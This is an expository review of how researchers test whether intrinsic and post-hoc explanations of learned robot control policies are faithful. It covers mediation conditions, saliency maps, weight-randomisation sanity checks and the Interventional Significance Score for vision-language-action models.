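# Faithfulness of intrinsic explanations for learned robot control policies

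## Robot policies, explanations and what faithfulness means

A robot control policy is a function that maps what a robot observes, and usually an instruction, to the robot's next actions. In current research a neural network computes that function, and engineers fit the network's parameters to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. The resulting robot may open a cup or plug in a charger, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it made a particular movement. Some researchers therefore build policies that expose an intermediate step, such as a set of selected objects, a list of concepts or a written plan, and offer that step as the explanation for the action. Such an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the action, and a step can look sensible even if it had little effect on the robot's movement.

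### How a learned policy arrives at an action

Most such policies come from imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot learns from the recordings. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned policy as a mapping from states to actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict the person's actions from the recorded observations.

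Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* with an operator who moves two small arms by hand while two larger arms copy them. Fifty times a second, the system records the small arms' joint positions as the actions, and the larger arms' joint positions and images from four cameras as the observations. Trained on about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot could insert a battery or open a condiment cup in 80 to 90% of trials.

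This training penalises only mismatches with the recorded action, so a policy can come to rely on features that correlate with the expert's action without causing it. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) lists this risk among the reasons why good scores on recorded data can fail to carry over to a real robot. Suppose a person looks at the handle to open a door. A network trained on that person's demonstrations might use the handle's shadow instead, and in the training room nobody could tell from the arm's movements which one it used.

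A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *RT-2*. They divided each continuous quantity in a robot action (the gripper's displacement, its rotation and how far it is open) into 256 bins, wrote the action as a string of eight integers, and trained the model to output that string as text.

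Many newer VLAs use a separate network, called the action head, for the last stage. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches one to a frozen vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. The large model encodes the camera images and the instruction as a sequence of vectors, each 5,120 numbers long. The action head reads those vectors and the state of the robot's body, then turns random Gaussian noise into actions in four steps by flow matching, which learns a path from noise to data. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted together. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, a chunk holds 16 actions, and the robot executes eight of them before the policy receives new camera images. Zhao and colleagues had earlier adopted chunking to give a policy fewer chances to go wrong, since using chunks of k actions divides the number of predictions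 a task needs by k.

ScaleVLA generates no text before it acts. Its vectors are an intermediate representation, meaning something the policy computes between observation and action, but people cannot read them. To find out why the gripper went left, someone can apply an analysis tool to the finished policy or build a different policy with a readable intermediate step.

### Explanations from outside and from inside

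A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a policy after training. A familiar example is a saliency map, an overlay on the camera image that scores how much each region mattered to the output. An intrinsic explanation is a readable intermediate representation that the policy itself uses to compute the action.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines the term slightly differently, reserving "intrinsic" for models that a person can understand as a whole, such as small decision trees. Robotics papers often use the term more loosely. For example, *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) calls its policy intrinsically explainable because the policy picks a few objects out of a scene graph (a description of the scene as objects and the relations between them) and passes no other information about the scene to the part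 that generates actions. The networks before and after this selection are still as hard to understand as any others.

The source of an explanation doesn't determine its quality, which has at least two aspects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. The same distinction applies to robot policies. For example, a policy told to pick up a cup may display the word "cup", which is a plausible explanation, but it would be unfaithful if the arm were heading for the spot where the cup stood in every demonstration.

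Their warning about user studies is counterintuitive. A system could mark random content words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would find the marked words more convincing as an explanation, so they would trust the right answers more and do better at their task. Yet by design, the marks don't show how the system reached any answer. If users perform better with explanations, this shows only that the explanations tend to be more plausible when the answers are correct.

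Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement of explanations from tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same applies to scoring explanations against human-supplied labels. Checking whether a policy selected the objects that a person would have selected measures plausibility, however many objects one counts. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible-sounding rationalisations may increase people's trust in an agent without justifying that trust.

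### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin (2018) makes the general case for building the explanation into the model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues against training one model to make decisions and a second to explain the first, using examples from courts, hospitals and power grids.

Her first step is nearly a proof. If the second model matched the first everywhere, the two would be the same model, and the first would be unnecessary. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

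An explanation model can match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data that Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race. An explanation model could therefore reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the original model uses race.

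Saliency maps also fail by leaving out too much. They show where in the image the network is looking, but not what it does with that region. In Rudin's example, which uses a single photograph of a dog, the map given as evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map given as evidence for "transverse flute".

She proposes constraining a model's form so that a person can follow it. Her main example is a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, though she grants that interpretability is much harder even to define in computer vision.

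In a reply to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg write that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim, which needs the same tests as any post-hoc method before anyone relies on it. They cite the precedent of attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network weighs one part of its input against another. Researchers had assumed these weights were inherently interpretable until several experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

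The structure of robot policies with an exposed step is also a reason for caution. Rudin's opening step works because the explanation in her good case, a three-rule list, is the entire model. In these policies, one large network produces the exposed step, another turns it into motor commands, and a person can read only what passes between them. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and such policies sit towards the lightly constrained end. The design may well ensure that the action head receives the exposed step, but that does not mean the step is its only input or that a person reads the step correctly.

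### Three conditions

Write o for the observation, z for the exposed step and a for the action. The policy computes z from o, and then computes a from z and possibly from o again. In the notation of Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, who study policies that write text before acting, a policy π has the form

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o).

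The o inside the first factor is the source of much of the trouble, since it means that the action may draw on the scene directly. For z to explain a in the sense that people usually intend, three things have to be true:

1. The action a depends on z.
2. No information about the scene reaches a except through z.
3. z means what its label says.

The action a can be independent of z even when the wiring diagram shows an arrow from z to a. A network can learn weights close to zero for one of its inputs, and the training objective does not discourage this if the demonstrations make that input redundant.

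A bypass is a route by which information reaches the action without appearing in the explanation. Some bypasses are visible in the design, as when the action head reads both a written plan and the raw image features. A policy without a bypass has a bottleneck, an intermediate representation through which all information about the scene must pass. But bottlenecks can leak in ways that a diagram does not show. The instruction and the robot's joint positions can both carry information about the scene, and nearly every policy passes them straight to the action head, reasonably, because neither is a picture of the scene. For example, the instruction "take the cup to the left of the plate" contains a fact about where the cup is, and so do the joint angles of an arm that is already halfway to it.

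A slot that a designer labels "door position" does not necessarily represent the door's position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a pattern of activations represents something only if it corresponds suitably with features of the input, and through them with the outside world. Suppose the slot follows the position of a strip of tape on the door frame. The action depends on the slot, and the slot may even be a perfect bottleneck, but anyone who believes the reading "door: 10 cm" will be wrong once somebody moves the tape. A label can also be right but incomplete, as when a vector marked "cup" holds the cup's position mixed with the brightness of the room.

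### Watching and intervening

Foutter and colleagues distinguish behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness concerns only observed traces, and means that a policy's explanation fits its actions. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what the policy would do under interventions, which are deliberate changes to its intermediate values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural" in a related sense, for an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. On both accounts, behavioural faithfulness does not establish that an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

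The policies that Foutter and colleagues have in mind drive cars. Before it outputs a trajectory, the network writes a reasoning trace in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for a manoeuvre, and a short command such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". In the ideal case each part comes from the one just before it, in a chain from o through z₁, z₂ and z₃ to a. For a trace of n steps, they call the policy mechanistically faithful if, for every step k and every alternative value z′ₖ,

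p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[ p(a | zₙ) ],

where the average E runs over the later steps zₖ₊₁ … zₙ that the policy generates from z′ₖ.

The notation do(…) comes from the study of causation and marks a value that an experimenter has set by hand. So on the left-hand side somebody overwrites step k, leaves the scene and the earlier steps as they were, lets the policy carry on, and records the distribution of actions. On the right-hand side the remaining steps come from the overwritten value alone, and the action comes from the last step alone. The scene o stands on the left and has gone from the right. The equation can hold only if, once step k has its new value, neither the scene nor any earlier step makes a further difference to the action. That is the sense in which the trace mediates. With a single exposed step the condition shrinks to

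p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′).

Foutter and colleagues illustrate mechanistic faithfulness with a car on a straight road. If someone overwrites the command "lane keeping" with "turn right", the trajectory of a faithful policy must bend to the right. If the car keeps its lane, information about the scene has influenced the trajectory through some residual channel that bypasses the trace.

The equation expresses the no-bypass condition precisely. A policy that always outputs the same action satisfies it trivially, so dependence must be a separate requirement that the action respond to the scene at all. The equation also doesn't constrain what the trace means, so a policy that steers left whenever the trace reads "turn right", and right whenever it reads "turn left", satisfies it as well as one that steers in the stated direction.

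The condition is also extremely strict. "Turn right" does not specify how sharp the bend is or where the kerb runs, and a car steered by those two words alone could not stay on the road. Any policy with so terse a final step must also take some geometry from the image, and to that extent it fails the condition. This is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urge on more general grounds. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. Almost no explanation is strictly faithful, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks, and over which inputs.

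Intervening on every trace is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues check consistency instead. They train a critic to score whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the trajectory fits the command. They also show that, given a perfect judge, a mechanistically faithful policy passes every check. Passing doesn't establish faithfulness, however, since a policy can write a fully consistent trace and still compute its action along a path that bypasses it. The proof that faithful policies pass also depends on the meaning condition, because it counts a step as consistent when its information traces back to the previous step, whereas a judge reads the words in their ordinary sense. The car that steers left on "turn right" would satisfy the equation, but the judge would mark it as inconsistent.

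Foutter and colleagues call a trace functional if it improves performance, and stress that a functional trace may be unfaithful. If the success rate (the share of trial runs in which the robot completes the task) is higher with the trace than without it, then writing the trace helps, but the content of the trace may or may not have determined the action.

### A display that carries a fifth of the response

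A toy policy with two numbers in it makes the difference visible. The robot has to move its arm to a door. The policy displays its estimate of the door's position, z, and it also keeps a copy of the position, h, that no one sees. It computes

a = 0.2z + 0.8h.

In training the door stands at 10 cm. Both z and h are 10, so the arm goes to 2 + 8 = 10 cm. The display also reads 10, so it looks perfect to an observer. Moving the door does not change this, because both estimates follow it. If the door stands at 20 cm, the display reads 20 and the arm goes to 20 cm.

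If we leave the door at 10 cm and overwrite the display with 20 cm, the arm goes to 4 + 8 = 12 cm. Changing the display by 10 cm moves the arm by 2 cm, so the display accounts for a fifth of the response and the hidden copy accounts for the rest.

| What the experimenter does | z | h | Arm goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; door at 10 cm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves the door to 20 cm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
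| Overwrites the display with 20; door at 10 cm | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Sets the display to 0; door at 10 cm | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Moves the door to 20 cm and holds the display at 10 | 10 | 20 | 18 |

The mediation condition fails because the scene still affects where the arm goes when z is fixed. With the display at 20, the arm goes to 12 if the door is at 10 and to 20 if the door is at 20.

The weight need not be a fifth. Suppose the policy computes a = wz + (1 − w)h, where w is any weight between 0 and 1. As long as z and h agree, the arm goes to the right place and the training error is the same for every w. Training error on such demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a policy that relies on its display from one that ignores it. The example also bears on one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if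 and only if they use the same reasoning process. When z and h agree, these policies all make the same predictions, but their reasoning differs.

This difference can show in the arm's behavior in at least two ways. Glare on the camera may corrupt one estimate but not the other, so that the display reads 10 while the arm heads somewhere else. Or an operator may see that the display is wrong and correct it by hand, expecting the arm to follow, but with w = 0.2 the arm will make only a fifth of the correction.

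Real networks are not linear, so there is no single w. The share that z carries varies with the scene and the size of the change, and an experiment estimates it only for the changes tested.

### The standard tests

Deletion means removing all or part of the explanation and recording whether the action changes. In the toy policy, setting the display to 0 moves the arm from 10 to 8. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two refinements from the language literature. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the experimenter removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how much those parts influence the model on their own.

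Both refinements rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Redundancy violates this assumption. Suppose the door policy used the larger of z and h instead of a weighted sum. Deleting the display or the hidden copy alone would change nothing, because the other would still read 10. An experimenter who tried both deletions would conclude that neither number matters.

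Substitution replaces z with a different value of the proper kind, as in the third row of the table. It tests dependence, and the size of the response partly measures the bypass. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) applies it to a VLA that writes a reasoning trace, and reports that substituting the trace from a clean instruction recovers 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to a corrupted instruction. The direction of the change in z can matter as much as its size. In the policy that takes the larger number, overwriting the display with 20 moves the arm the full 10 cm, but overwriting it with 5 does not move the arm.

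Editing the scene means moving, removing or adding an object in front of the camera or in the image. If the policy is free to recompute everything, the edit mainly tests meaning, for example whether "door position" changes when somebody moves the door and leaves the tape where it was. It cannot detect a bypass, because the hidden copy updates too. To detect one, the experimenter edits the scene but holds z at its old value, so any change in the action must have come by another route. In the last row of the table, the arm goes to 18, which means that 8 cm of a possible 10 cm of movement came through the bypass.

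Randomising weights is a cruder check. The experimenter replaces the trained parameters with random ones, in the whole network or layer by layer, and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the policy learned. The test suits post-hoc methods that use the whole network. For an exposed step, the result depends on which layers are randomised. The step comes before the action head, so randomising the action head leaves it unchanged, whether or not the policy was faithful. For example, the door display would still read 10 cm while the arm moved at random.

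### What makes the tests hard on a robot

Many policies are partly random. ScaleVLA starts every chunk from fresh Gaussian noise. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that in policies of this type, the initial noise fully determines the chunk when the input and parameters are fixed. Two runs on the same scene with the same z can therefore produce different movements, and a careless comparison will attribute a difference caused by the noise to the intervention.

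The experimenter can use the same noise before and after the intervention, or draw many samples on each side and compare the distributions. Reusing the same noise requires fewer samples but can mislead. If half the demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a slight change in z may switch the path from left to right for one noise sample, which is a very large difference, and leave it unchanged for the next. The mediation condition concerns distributions, so strictly it requires comparing them, which takes many runs on hardware. In a real-robot comparison on plugging in a charger, Yu and colleagues report nine successes in ten trials for their largest model and four in ten for their smallest. With ten trials per model, a single run changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

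Another difficulty is that interventions produce inputs unlike anything in training. A blank plan, a feature vector of zeros or a photograph with a painted-in object may disrupt a network simply by being unfamiliar. Foutter and colleagues tested driving policies on scenes with synthetic hazards. They caution that none of the models had been trained on such imagery, and they treat the results only as a directional signal.

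Yu and colleagues' results on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered objects and surroundings, show how much unfamiliarity alone can reduce a policy's success. Every policy they tested did sharply worse. The one built on Qwen3-VL-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, fell from 93.2% success on one group of tasks to 11.6% when the surroundings changed. If someone had altered those scenes to test an explanation, most of the drop would not have been evidence for or against it. A helpful control is to make an equally large and odd edit to something the explanation marks as irrelevant.

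A robot's actions also change what it sees next. A small error at one step puts the arm in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next prediction is slightly worse, and the errors accumulate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstration data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. In their simulations, policies that sample their actions by diffusion (a relative of flow matching) are less affected, and chunking helps further.

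*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds that whether a small action error grows or shrinks depends on the robot's state. For example, over 50 steps, a 2 mm error would reach about 23 mm if it grew by 5% a step, but would fall below 0.2 mm if it shrank by 5% a step. The same intervention on z, with the same immediate effect on the action, could therefore ruin one run and have no lasting effect on another.

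For this reason, two ways of scoring a test, the change in the next action and the change in success rate, can disagree. The evidence comes from work on evaluating policies in general. *AutoEval* (2025) compared five policies and found only a weak correlation between their action error on recorded data and their success at the task. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* cites an earlier finding that the training checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out data could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested a set of policies with errors in their position readings. The policy that looked most robust when its actions were scored without affecting what it observed next was the most fragile once they did affect it.

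The door example also shows that success rates can mislead a tester about how much the display influences the arm. When somebody overwrites the display with 20, the arm ends up 2 cm off, and the display accounts for a fifth of the arm's response regardless of the gripper's tolerance. If the gripper can be 3 cm out and still catch the handle, every run succeeds, and a tester who looks only at success rates will conclude that the display has no influence. If the gripper can be only 1 cm out, every run fails, and the same tester will conclude that the display controls the arm.

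## Saliency maps and other explanations made after training

Researchers compute saliency maps for a finished policy either by differentiating the network or by altering the camera image and running the network again.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient map begins with one number y from the policy's output, such as the score for the action "left" or the gripper's displacement along one axis. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, gives the derivative ∂y/∂sᵢ for every pixel sᵢ, and the size of the derivative sets the pixel's brightness on the map. For policies that assign probabilities to a few discrete actions, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, use the score

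gᵢ = | Σₐ π(a | s) · ∂π(a | s)/∂sᵢ |

and divide every score by the largest one. A map costs one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

A derivative describes the effect of only very small changes. For the door policy a = 0.2z + 0.8h, the derivatives are exactly the weights, 0.2 and 0.8, because the policy is linear. In the version that uses the larger of the two numbers, when the display is 9.9 and the hidden copy is 10, the derivative with respect to the display is zero, yet overwriting the display with 20 moves the arm 10 cm. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) notes that changing an image in the direction of its gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so a bright pixel in the saliency map may reflect a change that no camera would record.

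Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply gradients to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, and each grid Aᵏ records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The method averages the derivative of y over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the grids with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

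αₖ = mean over i, j of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ).

Enlarging L to the size of the image gives a smooth blob over the regions that raised y. Dropping the negative totals makes sense for a score such as "dog", where they count as evidence against the label. But for a steering angle, a negative total means a push in the other direction, so a Grad-CAM map of "steer right" omits whatever was pushing the car left. Policies that encode images with a transformer have no final convolutional layer, so the user has to choose a substitute.

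### Perturbation maps and the Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues wanted maps for agents that had learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with the game's rewards as the signal. They blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. If I is the frame, A a blurred copy, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

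I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score for the spot is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

computed on the action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. They repeated this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame, which comes to 256 altered frames per map. They chose blur because a grey square adds edges and a colour that were not there before, and a network may respond to those. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

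*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that share this procedure but alter the image differently. One of them, RISE, hides many randomly chosen regions at once.

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the saliency map showed that, as the ball approached, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, made little difference. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a fully predictable opponent.

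The map alone cannot establish that conclusion, because their agent had a memory and the blur affected only the latest frame. An agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames would also have a low score for the ball, even if it was tracking the ball closely. When they shrank the memory vector by 1% to measure the effect of memory, the effect was strongest just before the ball hit the paddle, but they caution that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

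They also ran a test with a known answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and, as a hint, wrote the expert's chosen action into a row of pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play alone, but in all three games the maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust. After seeing the maps, 58.1% did, which still left about four in ten who didn't pick the right agent. Since the experimenters knew which agent relied on the hints, this user study avoids some of the trouble that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

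Xing and colleagues compared gradient and perturbation methods on a small grid world in which a red agent must fetch a green object and ignore two others. All five gradient methods, including Grad-CAM, gave noisy maps that also marked irrelevant features. The two perturbation methods highlighted only the agent and its target, but took longer to compute. Their maps are more plausible because they show what a person would consider relevant, but the comparison doesn't show that they are more faithful. To get clean maps quickly, Xing and colleagues trained a new policy to imitate the original while penalising gradients wherever the perturbation score was low. The resulting maps explain the new policy rather than the original.

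### Maps that survive random weights

In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made weight randomisation a test of saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a network's layers either cumulatively, from the output down until no trained weights remained, or one at a time while keeping the rest, and compared each new map with the original. A second test compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

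Similarity between maps was measured by the rank correlation between their pixel scores and by two measures of visual structure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods produced maps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data. These were guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines those fine-grained maps with Grad-CAM's coarse ones. Such maps can look convincing because they outline the objects in a photograph, as an edge detector does without using the network at all.

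Later work qualified the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map should highlight that object. On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

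*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied the check to object detectors, and it is now routine for new methods, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because randomising the weights would change its map entirely.

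### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims went beyond describing what the map highlighted and proposed what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

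They then tested three such stories on a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen itself, so the agent sees an ordinary frame.

The first explanation came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. If so, the bright spot should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. This suggests that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, but it may still have learned to aim at them in the places where it usually made them.

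The second test used Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, and one hypothesis was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These interventions changed the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly changed the score's brightness on the map. The correlations between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The score did matter to the agent, as the map indicated, but the map did not show how the agent used it.

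The third claim, based on observers' impressions, was that enemies became brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments covered only two deterministic games and one type of agent, but the method applies directly to robots, because a simulator can move a cup and render the scene again, and a person can move the cup by hand in a laboratory.

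### The Interventional Significance Score

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), a perturbation map for VLAs. Its masks follow RISE. They applied ISS to π0.5, which takes images from three cameras and generates continuous actions by flow matching.

For a given moment in a run, the procedure first records the policy's action on the original images V. It then draws N random masks on a coarse 7 × 7 grid. Each cell of a mask m is 1 with probability p, which keeps that part of the image, and otherwise 0. After enlarging the mask to the size of the image, the procedure blends the original with a blurred copy:

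Ṽ = V ⊙ m + V_blur ⊙ (1 − m).

The policy runs on each blended image, and δₖ is the squared distance between its action on the k-th image and its original action. Finally, each location i receives the changes from all the masks that blurred it:

Sᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] · Σₖ δₖ (1 − mₖ,ᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and p = 0.3. With these settings, a map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary action, so they recommend ISS for analysis after a run. To cover a whole episode, they compute maps at intervals and interpolate between them.

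They prove that the score is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws of masks equals the expected change in the action when location i is blurred and every other location is kept or blurred at random. A mask blurs location i with probability 1 − p, so the average of δ(1 − mᵢ) is (1 − p) · E[δ | mᵢ = 0], and dividing by 1 − p leaves E[δ | mᵢ = 0].

The proof assumes that the masks are independent draws and that the policy always gives the same action for the same image. For a flow-matching policy, the second assumption holds only if every run starts from the same noise. Interpreting the squared distance as a difference between distributions of actions requires further assumptions. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much they differ, equals the squared distance between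 their means divided by 2σ². Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation fails when the policy has several good options, such as two ways round an obstacle.

An unbiased estimate may still not measure what a reader wants to know. Suppose that only one of the 49 cells matters, the one containing the cup, and that blurring it changes the action by δ = 1. The cup's cell then scores 1. A cell of bare wall scores 0.7, because 70% of the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ranking is still correct, since the same constant is added to every cell. But a colour overlay would show the irrelevant wall at 70% of the cup's brightness unless somebody subtracted that constant first.

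### Does reliance on the background predict failure?

To turn the maps into a single number, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot's own body, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else, which they call nuisance. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the map's top-scoring k% that falls on nuisance regions. A policy that ignores the background should have a ratio near 0.

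The 49-cell example shows why it may not. The top 10% of the map is about five cells, which are the cup's cell and four others that score slightly higher than the rest by chance. If three quarters of the cells other than the cup's show background, the expected ratio is 0.6, even though the policy ignores the background. The problem is milder when the arm and the objects fill many cells. In the jar-closing episode on the project page of *Embodied Interpretability*, the ratio averages 0.17.

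Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 simulated episodes of 18 tasks. They tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task under each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across the 205 combinations of task and seed, NMR and success rate had a correlation of −0.77 at k = 10, the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs they tried. Success rates tended to be lower on tasks where more of the map's peak lay on the background.

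This correlation is weaker evidence about generalisation than it may appear. It pools familiar and new tasks, so part of it may come from the gap between the two groups. Success rates on the familiar tasks hardly varied between seeds, so the 205 points carry little more information than the 41 tasks. Tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much background the cameras capture. The policy never succeeded on three of the familiar tasks, including putting a ring on a peg, perhaps because they demand precision. In the lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues write that robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments, but they tested a single policy on many tasks. A direct test would measure NMR for several policies on familiar tasks and check whether it predicts which policies do best on new tasks.

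Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with only two older maps, both taken directly from π0.5's image encoder. One shows how much attention each patch of the image receives, and the other shows the length of the vector that represents each patch. They did not include Grad-CAM or the single moving blur of Greydanus and colleagues. They altered the texture, the geometry or patches of the background in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. The correlations for these alterations, in that order, were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for vector length.

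The test favors ISS because ISS is computed from changes in the action, while the other two measures never use the action. The test also alters patches using the same grid, probability and blur as the ISS masks. It doesn't show whether the brightest regions matter most, which would require comparing the effect of altering them with that of altering other regions.

A second comparison added noise to the background and measured how similar the maps were before and after, with higher similarity counted as better. A map that never changed would score a perfect 1. The similarity was 0.995 for ISS maps, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for vector length.

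### Are blurred patches fair inputs?

Every perturbation map depends on how the policy responds to images that no camera produced. Atrey and colleagues object that such images are inconsistent with the process that generates real ones, and that the network's function may not be well defined on them. The objection is serious for ISS, because at p = 0.3 each mask blurs about 70% of the image on average. (Zhang and colleagues call p the keep probability in their algorithm but the masking ratio in their table of settings, which would suggest that 30% is blurred.) In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the average vector from the training data replaces part of the encoded image, which is a gentler change, but the procedure they run blurs pixels.

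Blur has the advantage of preserving the rough colour and layout of a scene while adding few new edges. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that disturbed the action least, which is an odd aim for a method that measures changes. They take the small remaining change as a sign that the policy still works on masked images, but the average change was 0.0010 on familiar tasks and 0.0064 on new ones. The policy may depend more on the image in new scenes, or its actions may just be easier to disturb there, and the maps cannot show which.

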